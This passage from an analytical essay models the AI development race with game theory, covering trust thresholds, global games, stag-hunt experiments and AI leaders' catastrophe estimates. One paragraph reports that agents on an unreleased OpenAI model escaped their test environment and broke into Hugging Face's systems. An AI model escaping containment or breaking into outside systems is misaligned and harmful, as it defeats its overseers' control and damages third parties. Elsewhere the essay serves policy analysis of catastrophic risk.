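If the winner takes everything (W = 1), restraint is the best reply to restraint (R > T) only when C is above 1.59, and the best reply to racing (S > P) only when C is above 8.86. Between these values the game is an assurance game. When W is 0.7, the range runs from 0.81 to 5.91, so a smaller prize makes both conditions easier to meet.

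| C | R | T | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Assurance game | 79% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Assurance game | 31% |
| 8 | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.78 | −0.80 | Assurance game | 3% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Restraint is dominant | Not needed |

The upper limit exists because a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, and its win is safe. A lone racer creates a 12.3 percent risk of catastrophe, and a second racer raises it to 15 percent. The extra 2.7 points hardly matter when C is small, but as C grows they eventually outweigh the better chance of winning. In RAND's model, a restrained winner suffers the full harm if its rival accelerated, so pausing while a rival races never reduces the danger. That makes sense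 for harms that acceleration causes regardless of who wins, such as a war. For loss of control over the winning system, Roussel and colleagues' assumption that a restrained winner is safe is more natural.

They sort the possible games into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable:

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
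| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

States face a prisoner's dilemma in Preemption and an assurance game in Trust. Subversion can arise only when one state is well ahead. The leader is then confident enough of winning to take no chances with safety, while the laggard sees cutting corners as its only hope of winning.

When one developer has a lead, the Trust world covers a narrower range of C. The laggard has more to gain from racing, so it matches restraint only at a higher C, while the leader is ready to pause unconditionally at a lower C. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time at equal effort, Trust covers C from 2.79 to 4.31, compared with 1.59 to 8.86 at parity. Trust disappears once the leader's chance reaches 79 percent, so in this model the assurance game requires fairly closely matched rivals.

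### Where the 15 percent comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51.4 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent likelihood of extremely bad outcomes. These shares don't yield a particular probability. The 38 percent figure comes from a 2023 survey that, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), told respondents to assume that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Their answers therefore concern the total risk from such AI. The model depends on the difference in risk between racing and pausing, which equals the total only if a pause removes all the risk, as the model assumes.

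That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that a winner that paused still has a 10 percent chance of losing control, while the risk for a winner that raced stays at 15 percent and racing gives the same speed advantage. With W at 1, R > T then requires C to exceed about 6.0 instead of 1.59, so a catastrophe must be nearly four times as bad for restraint to be the best reply.

In the model, a racer gains speed only by giving up safety, so lowering the risk of racing also lowers its advantage. The threshold for C is 2.9 if racing carries a 5 percent risk and 3.8 if it carries a 1 percent risk, and it never exceeds 4, however small the risk becomes. Taken literally, this means that a state that considers catastrophe more than four times as bad as victory is good would match a rival's pause even if racing were almost perfectly safe. But developers can also go faster without making their systems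 more dangerous, for example by buying more chips, so the probability of catastrophe surely matters more than the model implies.

In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, Roussel and colleagues caution that the threshold may not have been crossed, because heavy investment and competitive rhetoric suggest that the major powers still think racing is worthwhile. But states in the Trust world would also invest heavily if each expected the other to race. Their spending therefore rules out Safe Harmony but is consistent with either Preemption or Trust.

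*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. Each unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money, but also added to that player's risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers calculate that safe and unsafe play are both equilibria when the maximum is between about 52 and 92 percent, a range that includes the two higher-risk groups.

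Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Participants often chose the unsafe option even at 90 percent. In an exploratory analysis, they were more likely to do so if their opponent had just done the same. Each player's risk was private, so the game differs from one in which a single racer endangers everyone. Still, one would expect this result between the thresholds, where each player's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do.

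## Whose losses and whose estimates enter a developer's choice

Several heads of AI developers have said in public that AI could end in catastrophe, and some have estimated the probability. A developer's payoffs in the formulas above also depend on which losses it counts, how dangerous it thinks its own work is, and what it hopes to gain, so such an estimate alone does not show which game developers are playing.

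### What the leaders' estimates measure

Elon Musk of xAI told the Chinese state broadcaster in late September 2026 that he saw about a 90 percent chance of a good outcome and a 10 percent chance of a bad one, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). In March 2025 he had put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. International Business Times UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* claims that he repeated this range to *The Economist* in July 2026. But in the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the interviewer mentions the range, Musk replies only that the risk is "not zero", and when she presses him he starts talking about the heat death of the universe.

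Dario Amodei of Anthropic resists giving a single figure. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts Amodei's estimate at 10 to 25 percent without saying when he gave it. When CNN asked him in September 2026 about a colleague's estimate of more than 10 percent, he objected that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* (International Business Times Australia) quotes him as saying that the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right path and could be "even higher than that" on the wrong one.

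Sam Altman of OpenAI also declines to give a number. In July 2026 he said that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September he said he didn't know how anyone could arrive at a figure such as 10 percent, but that the exact number hardly mattered. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", developers must act to avoid taking the risk at all. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that humanity stands in the foothills of the singularity, the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. His remark, reported in NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*, is about how close such AI is and gives no probability of disaster.

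Musk's figures are estimates of total risk, whereas R > T depends on the risk that racing adds. Amodei's answer comes closest to separating the two, because the difference in risk between his two paths is the part that depends on conduct. But those paths are choices for the whole industry and for governments. His answer is good evidence that he prefers restraint by all to racing by all (R > P), which is true in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't show how much danger he thinks Anthropic would add by racing alone.

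The colleague whose estimate CNN brought up was Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. This too is an estimate of total risk, and it comes from an employee who does not set the company's pace. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such numbers. The lack of data matters less for predicting behaviour, since players act on their beliefs, well founded or not. But a belief with so little data behind it can easily shift towards whatever suits its holder.

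### Losses that fall on other people

The lowest thresholds in the previous section came from counting the loss of humanity's whole future as part of ruin. Nearly all of that loss would fall on people with no connection to the company making the choice, many of them not yet born. A company that considers only its own interests leaves their loss out.

Limited liability further reduces the losses that enter a developer's choice, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Suppose a company is worth 100 today, would be worth 1,000 if it won the race, and would be worth nothing after a catastrophe. If all its rivals had stopped for good, a shareholder who cared only about money would want it to carry on alone unless the probability of catastrophe was above 90 percent, because a 10 percent chance of 1,000 is worth the same as the company's current value of 100. The amount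 of damage to everyone else would not change the shareholder's calculation.

Extinction, however, would also kill the shareholders and executives. If the shareholder values his own survival at 9,900 on the same scale, he loses 10,000 in all from ruin, and the threshold falls from 90 percent to about 8 percent. Limited liability therefore distorts the choice most in disasters that people survive, such as a cyberattack that costs the public far more than the company is worth. In an extinction, private and public interests are much closer, even if an executive counts only his own life and those of people he loves.

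Fear for one's own life restrains only people who think their choice affects the outcome. When the *Economist* interviewer asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up, he answered that "you can't do anything about it", according to *Elon Musk on AI*. Someone who expects others to build dangerous AI whatever he does will think that holding back leaves the risk to his own life unchanged, at least until the others stop.

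Altman fears that humanity could lose control to AI and that one person, company or country could become far too powerful, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. Loss of control would ruin a developer that raced alone, so it lowers T, the payoff for racing while the other holds back. Domination by one company would harm everyone else, so it lowers S, the payoff of the developer that held back. A leader who fears both has reason to match restraint but also to avoid being the only one restraining.

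People who work at these companies also care about more than money. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused developers of gambling with human civilisation, gave up stock options in the company, which was expected to go public soon. Altman has said that he would be happy to tell investors that OpenAI was acting "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Coxon's choice is the better evidence because he has already made the sacrifice, although he didn't run the company. Non-financial motives weaken the argument from shareholders' interests, but some of them, such as the wish to cure diseases, can make a developer want to go faster.

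### Trust in one's own methods

Suppose a developer in the running example of an assurance game trusts its own safety methods. It then sees less danger in racing alone, so T rises from 3 to 5. T is now above R, which is 4, so the developer is back in a prisoner's dilemma. Its confidence might also raise P, since it could win a contested race and build a safe system, but the payoffs would stay in the same order even with P at 3.

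The earlier example with probabilities shows how such a developer can still think the danger is high. In that example, the developer valued a catastrophe at 0, a rival's safe victory at 4, restraint by both at 8 and its own safe victory at 10. Suppose it still expects a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if its rival races alone, but only a 10 percent risk if it races alone itself. If both race, it thinks each is equally likely to win, and expects a 40 percent risk if the rival wins and a 20 percent risk if it wins itself.

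| What the developer believes | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers are equally dangerous | 8 | 7 | 4.2 | 2.8 | Assurance game |
| Its own methods are safer | 8 | 9 | 5.2 | 2.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If asked, this developer would honestly put the chance that the current race ends in catastrophe at 30 percent. It would still race if its rival stopped, as long as it put its own risk below 20 percent. Proof that the rival was holding back wouldn't change its decision, which depends on how safe it believes itself to be.

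Two developers can each believe they are safer than the other, though at most one can be right. If both believe this but their methods are equally dangerous, their actual payoffs are in the first row of the table, but they act on those in the second. They race and get 4.2 each when they could have had 8. One overconfident developer is enough to cause this if its rival knows how it sees the game.

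Altman seems alert to this kind of confidence in others. He told *Fortune* that no lab had solved alignment and that he got nervous when he heard rumours of people who thought they had solved it well enough to keep training. But Mint reports him as saying that OpenAI has not taken a 10 percent risk of destroying humanity and would not do so. If he finds even a 6 percent risk unacceptable, the formula for a complete stop implies that he considers ruin about 16 times as bad as winning is good. He would then hold back if he thought OpenAI's own work carried such a risk. He denies that it does, so we can infer little from his rejection of the risk about how he would respond to a rival's restraint.

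In an interview broadcast on 20 October 2026, Musk argued that nobody can stop the race alone and that taking part at least gives him some means of steering it. His main principle for safe AI is that it should seek the truth and be curious about the universe, which would give it reason to value human civilisation, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). A developer with its own approach to safety has a reason to want its system to come first. Yet Musk's history gives reason to be wary of this reasoning. He told *The Economist* that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then split off from OpenAI, and that all this sped AI up, which "wasn't really my intention".

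There is less evidence of this attitude in Amodei's statements. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says he believes deeply in "our ability to prevail", but he is writing about humanity rather than Anthropic. On CNN he pointed out that Coxon had praised Anthropic as the most responsible company in the industry. That only compares Anthropic with its rivals, and a company can be the most careful in its field and still think its own work very dangerous.

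Accidents can undermine a developer's trust in its own methods. In the summer of 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called it OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* quotes him as saying it was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. In the running example, the overconfident developer returns to the assurance game once an accident removes more than 1 of the 2 points that confidence had added to T. The effect on its competitors is less certain, because they might conclude either that they are all in danger or that the accident came from carelessness they don't share.

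### Benefits that will not wait

A developer might also accept the danger because it wants the benefits soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this case for racing, which they go on to reject. AGI that does what people intend could speed up economic growth, cure diseases and counteract ageing, and it is better to have these benefits sooner. Delay therefore lowers the value of restraint. If it reduces R from 8 to 6.5 in the example with probabilities, racing alone, which is worth 7, becomes the better choice, even though the developer still sees a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and doesn't especially trust its own methods.

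This complicates the reply that executives would die in an extinction too. They will eventually die even without one, so an ageing executive who hopes that AI will extend his life may see a long delay as a threat to it. Someone who cares about future generations has much less reason to hurry, because those generations can benefit even if the technology comes later.

Musk told *The Economist* that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. A stop button would halt every developer at once, so fear of rivals can't be the reason for not pressing it. Taken at face value, the remark means he prefers racing by all to restraint by all (P > R), which rules out both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. But he hedged the remark with "perhaps" and "at times", and it concerned a complete stop, which would give up the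 benefits that a slowdown would only postpone. In September, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Amodei's reason for speed has more to do with who develops advanced AI first. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarises his view that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. This gives an American company a reason to keep going while Chinese developers do. It gives a much weaker reason to race another American company, and no reason for speed if everybody has stopped.

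### The most optimistic developer

Even if most developers have the payoffs of an assurance game, one that doesn't can keep the others racing. With the values in the earlier example, a developer would match the others' restraint if it put the risk of racing alone above 20 percent. Suppose five such developers estimate that risk at 5, 15, 25, 30 and 40 percent. The average is 23 percent, and three of the five would hold back if all the others did, but the two with the lowest estimates would race anyway. If the other three hold back only if everyone does, all five race.

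The problem grows with the number of developers. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of estimating the risk to be above the threshold, the chance that all of them do is 64 percent for two developers, 33 percent for five, and 11 percent for ten. Real estimates aren't independent, because developers see much of the same evidence, so the decline should be less steep. But developers aren't a random sample of opinion, because people who think the work is too dangerous are less likely to start an AI company or stay at one. Coxon's resignation shows that some employees put conscience above money, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer researcher who was worried about the risk.

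AI leaders may disagree more about how much risk is acceptable than about how large the risk is. Musk puts the risk at about 10 percent and has doubts about pressing a stop button, while Altman calls even 6 percent unacceptable. Better evidence about the size of the risk wouldn't settle how much of it is acceptable.

Evidence could still bring developers' estimates closer together, and every developer sees public accidents. The Hugging Face incident is an imperfect test of this. Altman said it changed his view of what safety required. About two months after the break-in, Musk gave a figure of 10 percent, which is at the bottom of the range he gave in 2025. The difference between two offhand numbers is weak evidence, but there is no sign in them that the incident alarmed him.

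### Whether racing still dominates when the danger counts

All these differences explain how a developer that fears catastrophe could be in a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes a stronger claim. He argues that racing by all is the only equilibrium even when developers take catastrophic risk fully into account. His paper treats overwork, climate change, bank runs and AI as examples of one structure, with five conditions:

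- Several players decide independently.
- Each player's choice to race harms the others.
- Racing is the dominant strategy.
- Everyone would prefer restraint by all to racing by all.
- Nobody can effectively enforce restraint.

Dasdan proves that if racing is the dominant strategy for every developer, the only Nash equilibrium is for all of them to race. The proof is sound, but dominance alone guarantees that result, so whether it applies to AI depends on whether racing is dominant for AI developers.

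Dasdan considers two cases. If rivals accelerate, a developer that holds back becomes obsolete. If rivals hold back, a developer that accelerates gains a decisive advantage and may capture the entire market. He subtracts nothing for the risk of catastrophe in either case. He brings in that risk only afterwards, when he argues that mutual restraint would leave everyone better off. The winner of a race, he says, would probably deploy an unsafe system, so the expected value of winning is "negative even for the victor".

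If that is true of a developer that races alone, T is negative. R is positive, because on Dasdan's account mutual restraint still brings the benefits of AI, with less risk and no loss of competitive position. R is then greater than T, so racing is not dominant. Dasdan states in his proof that without dominance, cooperation can be the best reply to cooperation, and mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. The game could therefore be an assurance game, which he means to rule out.

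His conclusion could still hold if winning had a negative value only in a contested race, so that T exceeded R even though P was negative. The paper would have to show this, but its case for dominance doesn't compare the danger of racing alone with the danger of racing against others.

The same problem affects Dasdan's treatment of bank runs. He counts withdrawing money as dominant, but he explains that a depositor benefits from withdrawing "if others might withdraw". A depositor who is sure that everyone else will stay in has no such reason to withdraw. A bank run is therefore much closer to a stag hunt, and deposit insurance prevents it by removing the fear that others will run.

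Dasdan acknowledges that his argument requires developers to let catastrophic risk affect their decisions, an assumption he calls "more tenuous" than the claim that the risk is serious. He suggests that developers see falling behind as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as only possible and further off. Developers who think this way may well prefer to race even when their rivals hold back, but only because they give the danger less weight than he thinks it deserves.

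## Why developers who want restraint may still race

Suppose every developer takes the danger seriously enough to hold back whenever the others do. They are then playing an assurance game, and none wants to exploit a rival's restraint. They can still end up racing, because each has to choose before it knows what the others will do.

### How much trust restraint requires

Let *q* be a developer's own estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain. If the developer restrains too, it gets R with probability *q* and S otherwise. If it races, it gets T with probability *q* and P otherwise. Restraint is therefore the better choice when

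*q*R + (1 − *q*)S > *q*T + (1 − *q*)P.

Solving for *q* gives the trust threshold:

*q* > (P − S) ÷ ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what a developer loses by restraining while its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing while its rival restrains. In the running example, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, these losses are 2 and 1, so the threshold is two thirds. A developer that is 60 percent confident that its rival will restrain expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. It should therefore race, even though it thinks its rival will probably restrain and it would much prefer that both did.

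If both developers are 60 percent confident, both race. Each underestimates how much the other wants restraint, although its doubt that the other will hold back proves correct. Once they see each other racing, neither can tell whether the other raced out of fear or ambition, so each will probably become even less confident.

A developer may therefore race even when it is confident in its rival's motives. Suppose A is 90 percent sure that B would rather match restraint than exploit it. If B does have that preference, it will still hold back only if it trusts A, and A puts the chance of that at 70 percent. A is then only 63 percent confident that B will hold back, which is below the threshold, so A races.

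The distance between the two equilibria, R − P, does not appear in the formula, so widening it does not by itself reduce the trust needed, contrary to what Katzke and Futerman wrote. If P and S both fall by 10 in the running example, mutual racing becomes far worse, but the threshold is still two thirds. A more destructive race is easier to escape only if the extra harm also makes racing alone less attractive, or narrows the gap between the payoffs from joining a race and staying out of it.

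### The better equilibrium and the safer one

An assurance game has two equilibria, and in 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for deciding which one rational players would reach. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) applies both to the stag hunt. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if both players get more from it than from the other. In an assurance game, that is always mutual restraint. An equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action, as hare hunting was in Skyrms's example. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant when the trust threshold is below 50 percent, and racing is when it is above.

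In the running example, the criteria conflict because restraint is payoff-dominant and racing is risk-dominant. The conflict goes away if the danger is great enough. In RAND's basic model, if a catastrophe causes a loss of 20, the game becomes an assurance game once racing adds an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, but racing remains risk-dominant until the added risk reaches 16 percent.

### How slight uncertainty can settle the matter

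If both players know the payoffs exactly, and each knows that the other knows them, they don't have to make the safer choice. Each can expect restraint from the other and be right. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that this possibility can disappear when each player is slightly unsure of the payoffs. In its "global games", chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error.

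The following game adapts a two-investor example from *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), with restraint in place of investing. Racing always yields 0. Restraint yields θ if both developers restrain and θ − 1 if only one does, so θ measures how much shared restraint is worth. Racing is dominant if θ is below 0, and restraint is dominant if θ is above 1. Between 0 and 1, the game is an assurance game with a trust threshold of 1 − θ.

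Suppose each developer's estimate of θ has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The argument then proceeds step by step:

1. A developer whose estimate is below 0 races, whatever it expects of the other.
2. A developer with an estimate just above 0 needs to be almost certain that its rival will restrain. It can't be, because the rival's estimate may well be below 0. Even if every rival with a positive estimate restrained, a developer with an estimate below about 0.027 would do better to race.
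3. Both developers can work this out, so each now expects a rival with an estimate below 0.027 to race. That makes racing the better choice for any estimate below about 0.050, and the next round of reasoning raises the figure to 0.071.

The steps get smaller but continue until they reach one half. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where restraint is dominant, and also ends at one half. The only strategy left is to race if the estimate is below one half and restrain if it is above, which is also the risk-dominant choice.

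If θ is 0.4, for example, mutual restraint would give each developer 0.4 more than mutual racing. Both developers race even though they are practically certain that they are in an assurance game. Smaller errors don't prevent this, because they shorten each step without changing where the steps end.

Real executives may not reason through dozens of such steps, but Morris and Shin show that a player reaches the same decision if it trusts its own estimate and treats the other's choice as a coin toss. Even odds are a natural guess for an undecided developer, which has no idea whether its rival sees more or less danger than it does. In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz trace the result to this ignorance about whose estimate is higher.

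For AI developers, the result depends on how much of the evidence about danger is private. A developer may know things about its own models that others don't, but everybody hears about a public accident, and everybody knows that the others have heard. If public information is precise enough, both equilibria are possible again, so restraint at θ = 0.4 is achievable but not guaranteed.

### A race that almost nobody wants

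A developer may also be unsure how its rival weighs the danger against the prize, even if they agree about the danger itself. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study this kind of doubt in a model where two states choose whether to build a new weapon. Both get 0 if neither builds. Building costs a state *c*, and a state that builds alone also gains μ from being ahead. A state that holds back while the other builds loses *d*. In the letters used for the other games:

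- R = 0
- T = μ − *c*
- P = −*c*
- S = −*d*

Each state knows its own *c* but not the other's, and *c* can include political and moral costs as well as money. Because *d* is larger than any possible *c*, every state would rather join a race than be left behind. Every state also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. A state whose *c* is below μ is a committed racer, since it gains by building even if the other does not. All other states have the payoffs of an assurance game.

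A state races if its cost is below (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*, where *p* is the probability that the other will race. Suppose two developers are in the same position, with *d* = 10, μ = 0.08 and costs equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Then only 1 percent of possible rivals are committed racers.

| Who races | Costs below | Share of possible rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Committed racers | 0.08 | 1% |
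| Those who fear the committed racers | 0.18 | 2.2% |
| Those who fear either of these groups | 0.30 | 3.8% |
| Those who fear any of these groups | 0.45 | 5.7% |

A developer whose cost of racing is 0.15 does not want to exploit anyone, but a 1 percent chance of losing 10 to a committed racer is enough to make it race. A developer with a cost of 0.25 then has to worry about both the committed racers and rivals like the first developer. By the twelfth step of this reasoning, more than half of all possible rivals race, and by the fifteenth, all of them do. In the only equilibrium, every developer races, although 99 percent of possible rivals would have matched restraint.

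Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost, where *F*(*c*) is the share of players whose cost is *c* or lower. They call this the multiplier condition. For the fear to keep spreading, enough players must have costs just above those of the players already racing. In the example, *F*(*c*) × *d* is 1.25*c*, so the condition holds. Suppose instead that 1 percent are committed racers and nearly all the others have costs between 4 and 8. Hardly anybody has a cost near 0.18, so the fear stops spreading almost at once. Restraint by nearly everyone is then an equilibrium, but so is universal racing.

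The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 imagined a householder and a burglar meeting at night, both armed. Each would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Jervis thought that arms races spiral partly because leaders don't understand what is happening. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players understand it perfectly and still race if they can't talk first. Talking can make a race very unlikely if committed racers are rare enough.

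These players already know that most of their rivals want restraint, so telling them would achieve nothing. They don't know whether the particular rival they face wants it. Baliga and Sjöström note that the fear cannot spread if even one side's preferences are public. Suppose everyone knows that A's cost is 4. A would not race over a 1 percent chance that B is a committed racer. B can rely on this, so it restrains too, unless it is a committed racer.

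AI developers seem to differ enough for the multiplier condition to be plausible. If some of them have attitudes to risk between Altman's and Musk's, they may be close to indifferent between restraint and racing, and the fear spreads through developers in that position. With only a handful of developers, however, their attitudes may be too far apart for the fear to spread from one to the next.

The model also assumes that a rival's racing always makes racing more attractive. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, a later paper on how conflicts start, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive only when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to back down. Moving first might bring an AI developer a large advantage, but a catastrophe would do great harm. Fear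 can spread among developers only if joining the race adds little to the danger, and the assurance game depends on the same condition.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people who would all gain from cooperating manage to do so without talking. The best-known early study, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), uses a minimum-effort game, which extends the stag hunt to a whole group. Each member chooses an effort from 1 to 7, pays for that effort, and earns a return that depends only on the lowest effort anyone chose.

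If the return is twice the group's lowest effort and each unit of effort costs 1, members earn 7 each when everyone chooses 7 and 1 each when everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 when another member chooses 1 loses 5. It is always best to match the lowest effort among the others, so the game has seven equilibria, one for each effort level. A teaching note by MobLab, which sells classroom versions of such games, describes the equilibrium at 7 as the best for all and also the riskiest.

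Van Huyck and colleagues had their groups play repeatedly and announced the outcome after each round. Choices quickly fell to 1, the worst of the seven equilibria. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that the original conclusion rested on only seven independent observations, but later experimenters have replicated the result many times. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, explains the pattern as gradual adaptation by players who are uncertain about one another. The standard refinements of Nash equilibrium do not explain it.

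Group size matters because one developer that races out of caution can spoil the result for the rest. Suppose five developers have the payoffs of the running example, and one developer racing ruins restraint for all of them. Each then needs to be two thirds confident that *all four* others will restrain themselves. If the others choose independently, it must be about 90 percent confident in each one.

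Pairs do better, but not reliably. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compared three two-player stag hunts, each played for 75 rounds by 64 people in eight sessions. The trust threshold was 80 percent in all three, but the games differed in how much a player lost by failing to match the other's choice. Dal Bó and colleagues later rescaled the data so that the gain from moving from mutual hare hunting to mutual stag hunting (R − P) equals 1.

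| Loss from hunting hare when the other hunts stag (R − T) | Loss from hunting stag alone (P − S) | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 53% | 31% |

The first row also includes 64 people from a later experiment with the same relative payoffs. Cooperation was lowest, and fell by the most percentage points, in the game where a mistake reduced a player's payoff most. The threshold was the same in every game, so it can't fully explain these differences.

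Players in Battalio and colleagues' experiment may have been responding to the relative safety of hare hunting rather than to the size of the losses, because the games with larger losses also made hare hunting safer relative to stag hunting. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the two, measuring relative riskiness by comparing how widely the payoffs from each choice could vary. Changing the relative riskiness while holding the size of the losses fixed had a sharp effect on behaviour, but increasing the losses while holding the relative riskiness fixed had no effect.

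Dal Bó and colleagues combined eight experiments with 970 participants and 18 sets of payoffs. Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria predicted behaviour well on its own. In the two games where hunting stag was risk-dominant, with a threshold of one third, nearly everybody hunted stag by the eighth round. Where hunting hare was risk-dominant, some sessions reached full cooperation by then and others reached none. In two of these games, about half the players hunted stag in the first round, but nobody did by the eighth.

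On average, though, people cooperated more when the trust threshold was lower, and this relationship grew stronger with experience. Natural caution does not seem to explain why so many people chose the hare. Some experimenters paid participants in lottery tickets, which was meant to remove the effect of attitudes to risk, but this made no consistent difference. Cooperation also seemed more common when the same pairs could expect to meet more often.

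Past success can also help. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) studied whether people carry lessons from one game to another by having participants play a series of similar stag hunts. The participants settled on the better equilibrium once a convention had emerged.

### What carries over to AI developers

The experiments support the central claim that people can fail to cooperate even when nobody gains by betraying a cooperator. They also suggest that a developer's trust threshold predicts its behaviour better than its preference for mutual restraint does. We can't infer any actual company's threshold from them, and the AI industry differs from the laboratory in several ways that affect how far the results apply.

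Larger incentives made no difference in these experiments, but even the larger sums were small, and it would be rash to assume the same result when the stake is human extinction. Hunting hare is attractive in the laboratory because it is nearly safe, whereas a developer that races is still exposed to a catastrophe. If people avoid hunting stag largely because it looks riskier than the alternative, that aversion should be weaker when both choices are frightening.

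Developers can also change course, while a participant in an experiment is stuck with a choice until the next round. Suppose a developer that restrains alone can detect its rival's racing early and catch up with modest losses, which raises its payoff, S, from 0 to 1.5. In the running example, the trust threshold then falls from 67 to 33 percent and restraint becomes risk-dominant. The ability to change course helps only if the developer notices the racing in time and a short lead isn't decisive.

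Other differences between the experiments and AI development make restraint harder for developers. Experimenters usually tell participants the exact payoffs and that the others face the same ones. Developers have to guess what their rivals expect to gain or lose, so they have the doubts in Baliga and Sjöström's model as well as those that participants have in the laboratory. Participants in the stag hunts also started with no history, and in most of the games at least half of them tried cooperation in the first round. AI developers are already racing, so a developer that wants to stop has years of evidence that its rivals do not.

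If fear is all that keeps developers racing, trust could end the race without changing what they want, but they may need a great deal of it. In the running example, a developer that starts out 60 percent confident that its rival will show restraint needs only modest reassurance to reach the threshold of two thirds. One that has watched its rival race for years might start at 10 percent, and to reach the same threshold it would need evidence 18 times as likely to appear if the rival were about to show restraint as if it were about to keep racing. The rival would need equally strong evidence about the developer, and each would have to know that the other had been convinced.

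## What leaders' calls for a slowdown reveal

In 2026, the heads of several leading developers called publicly for slower AI development. Almost everything these leaders have said shows only that they prefer restraint by all to racing by all (R > P). A developer in a prisoner's dilemma has that preference too, so the calls give a developer that doubts its rivals little evidence that they would match its restraint.

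### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the largest AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that as AI systems take over AI research, capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society might then need more time, but that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such research. The Decoder noted that they wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause.

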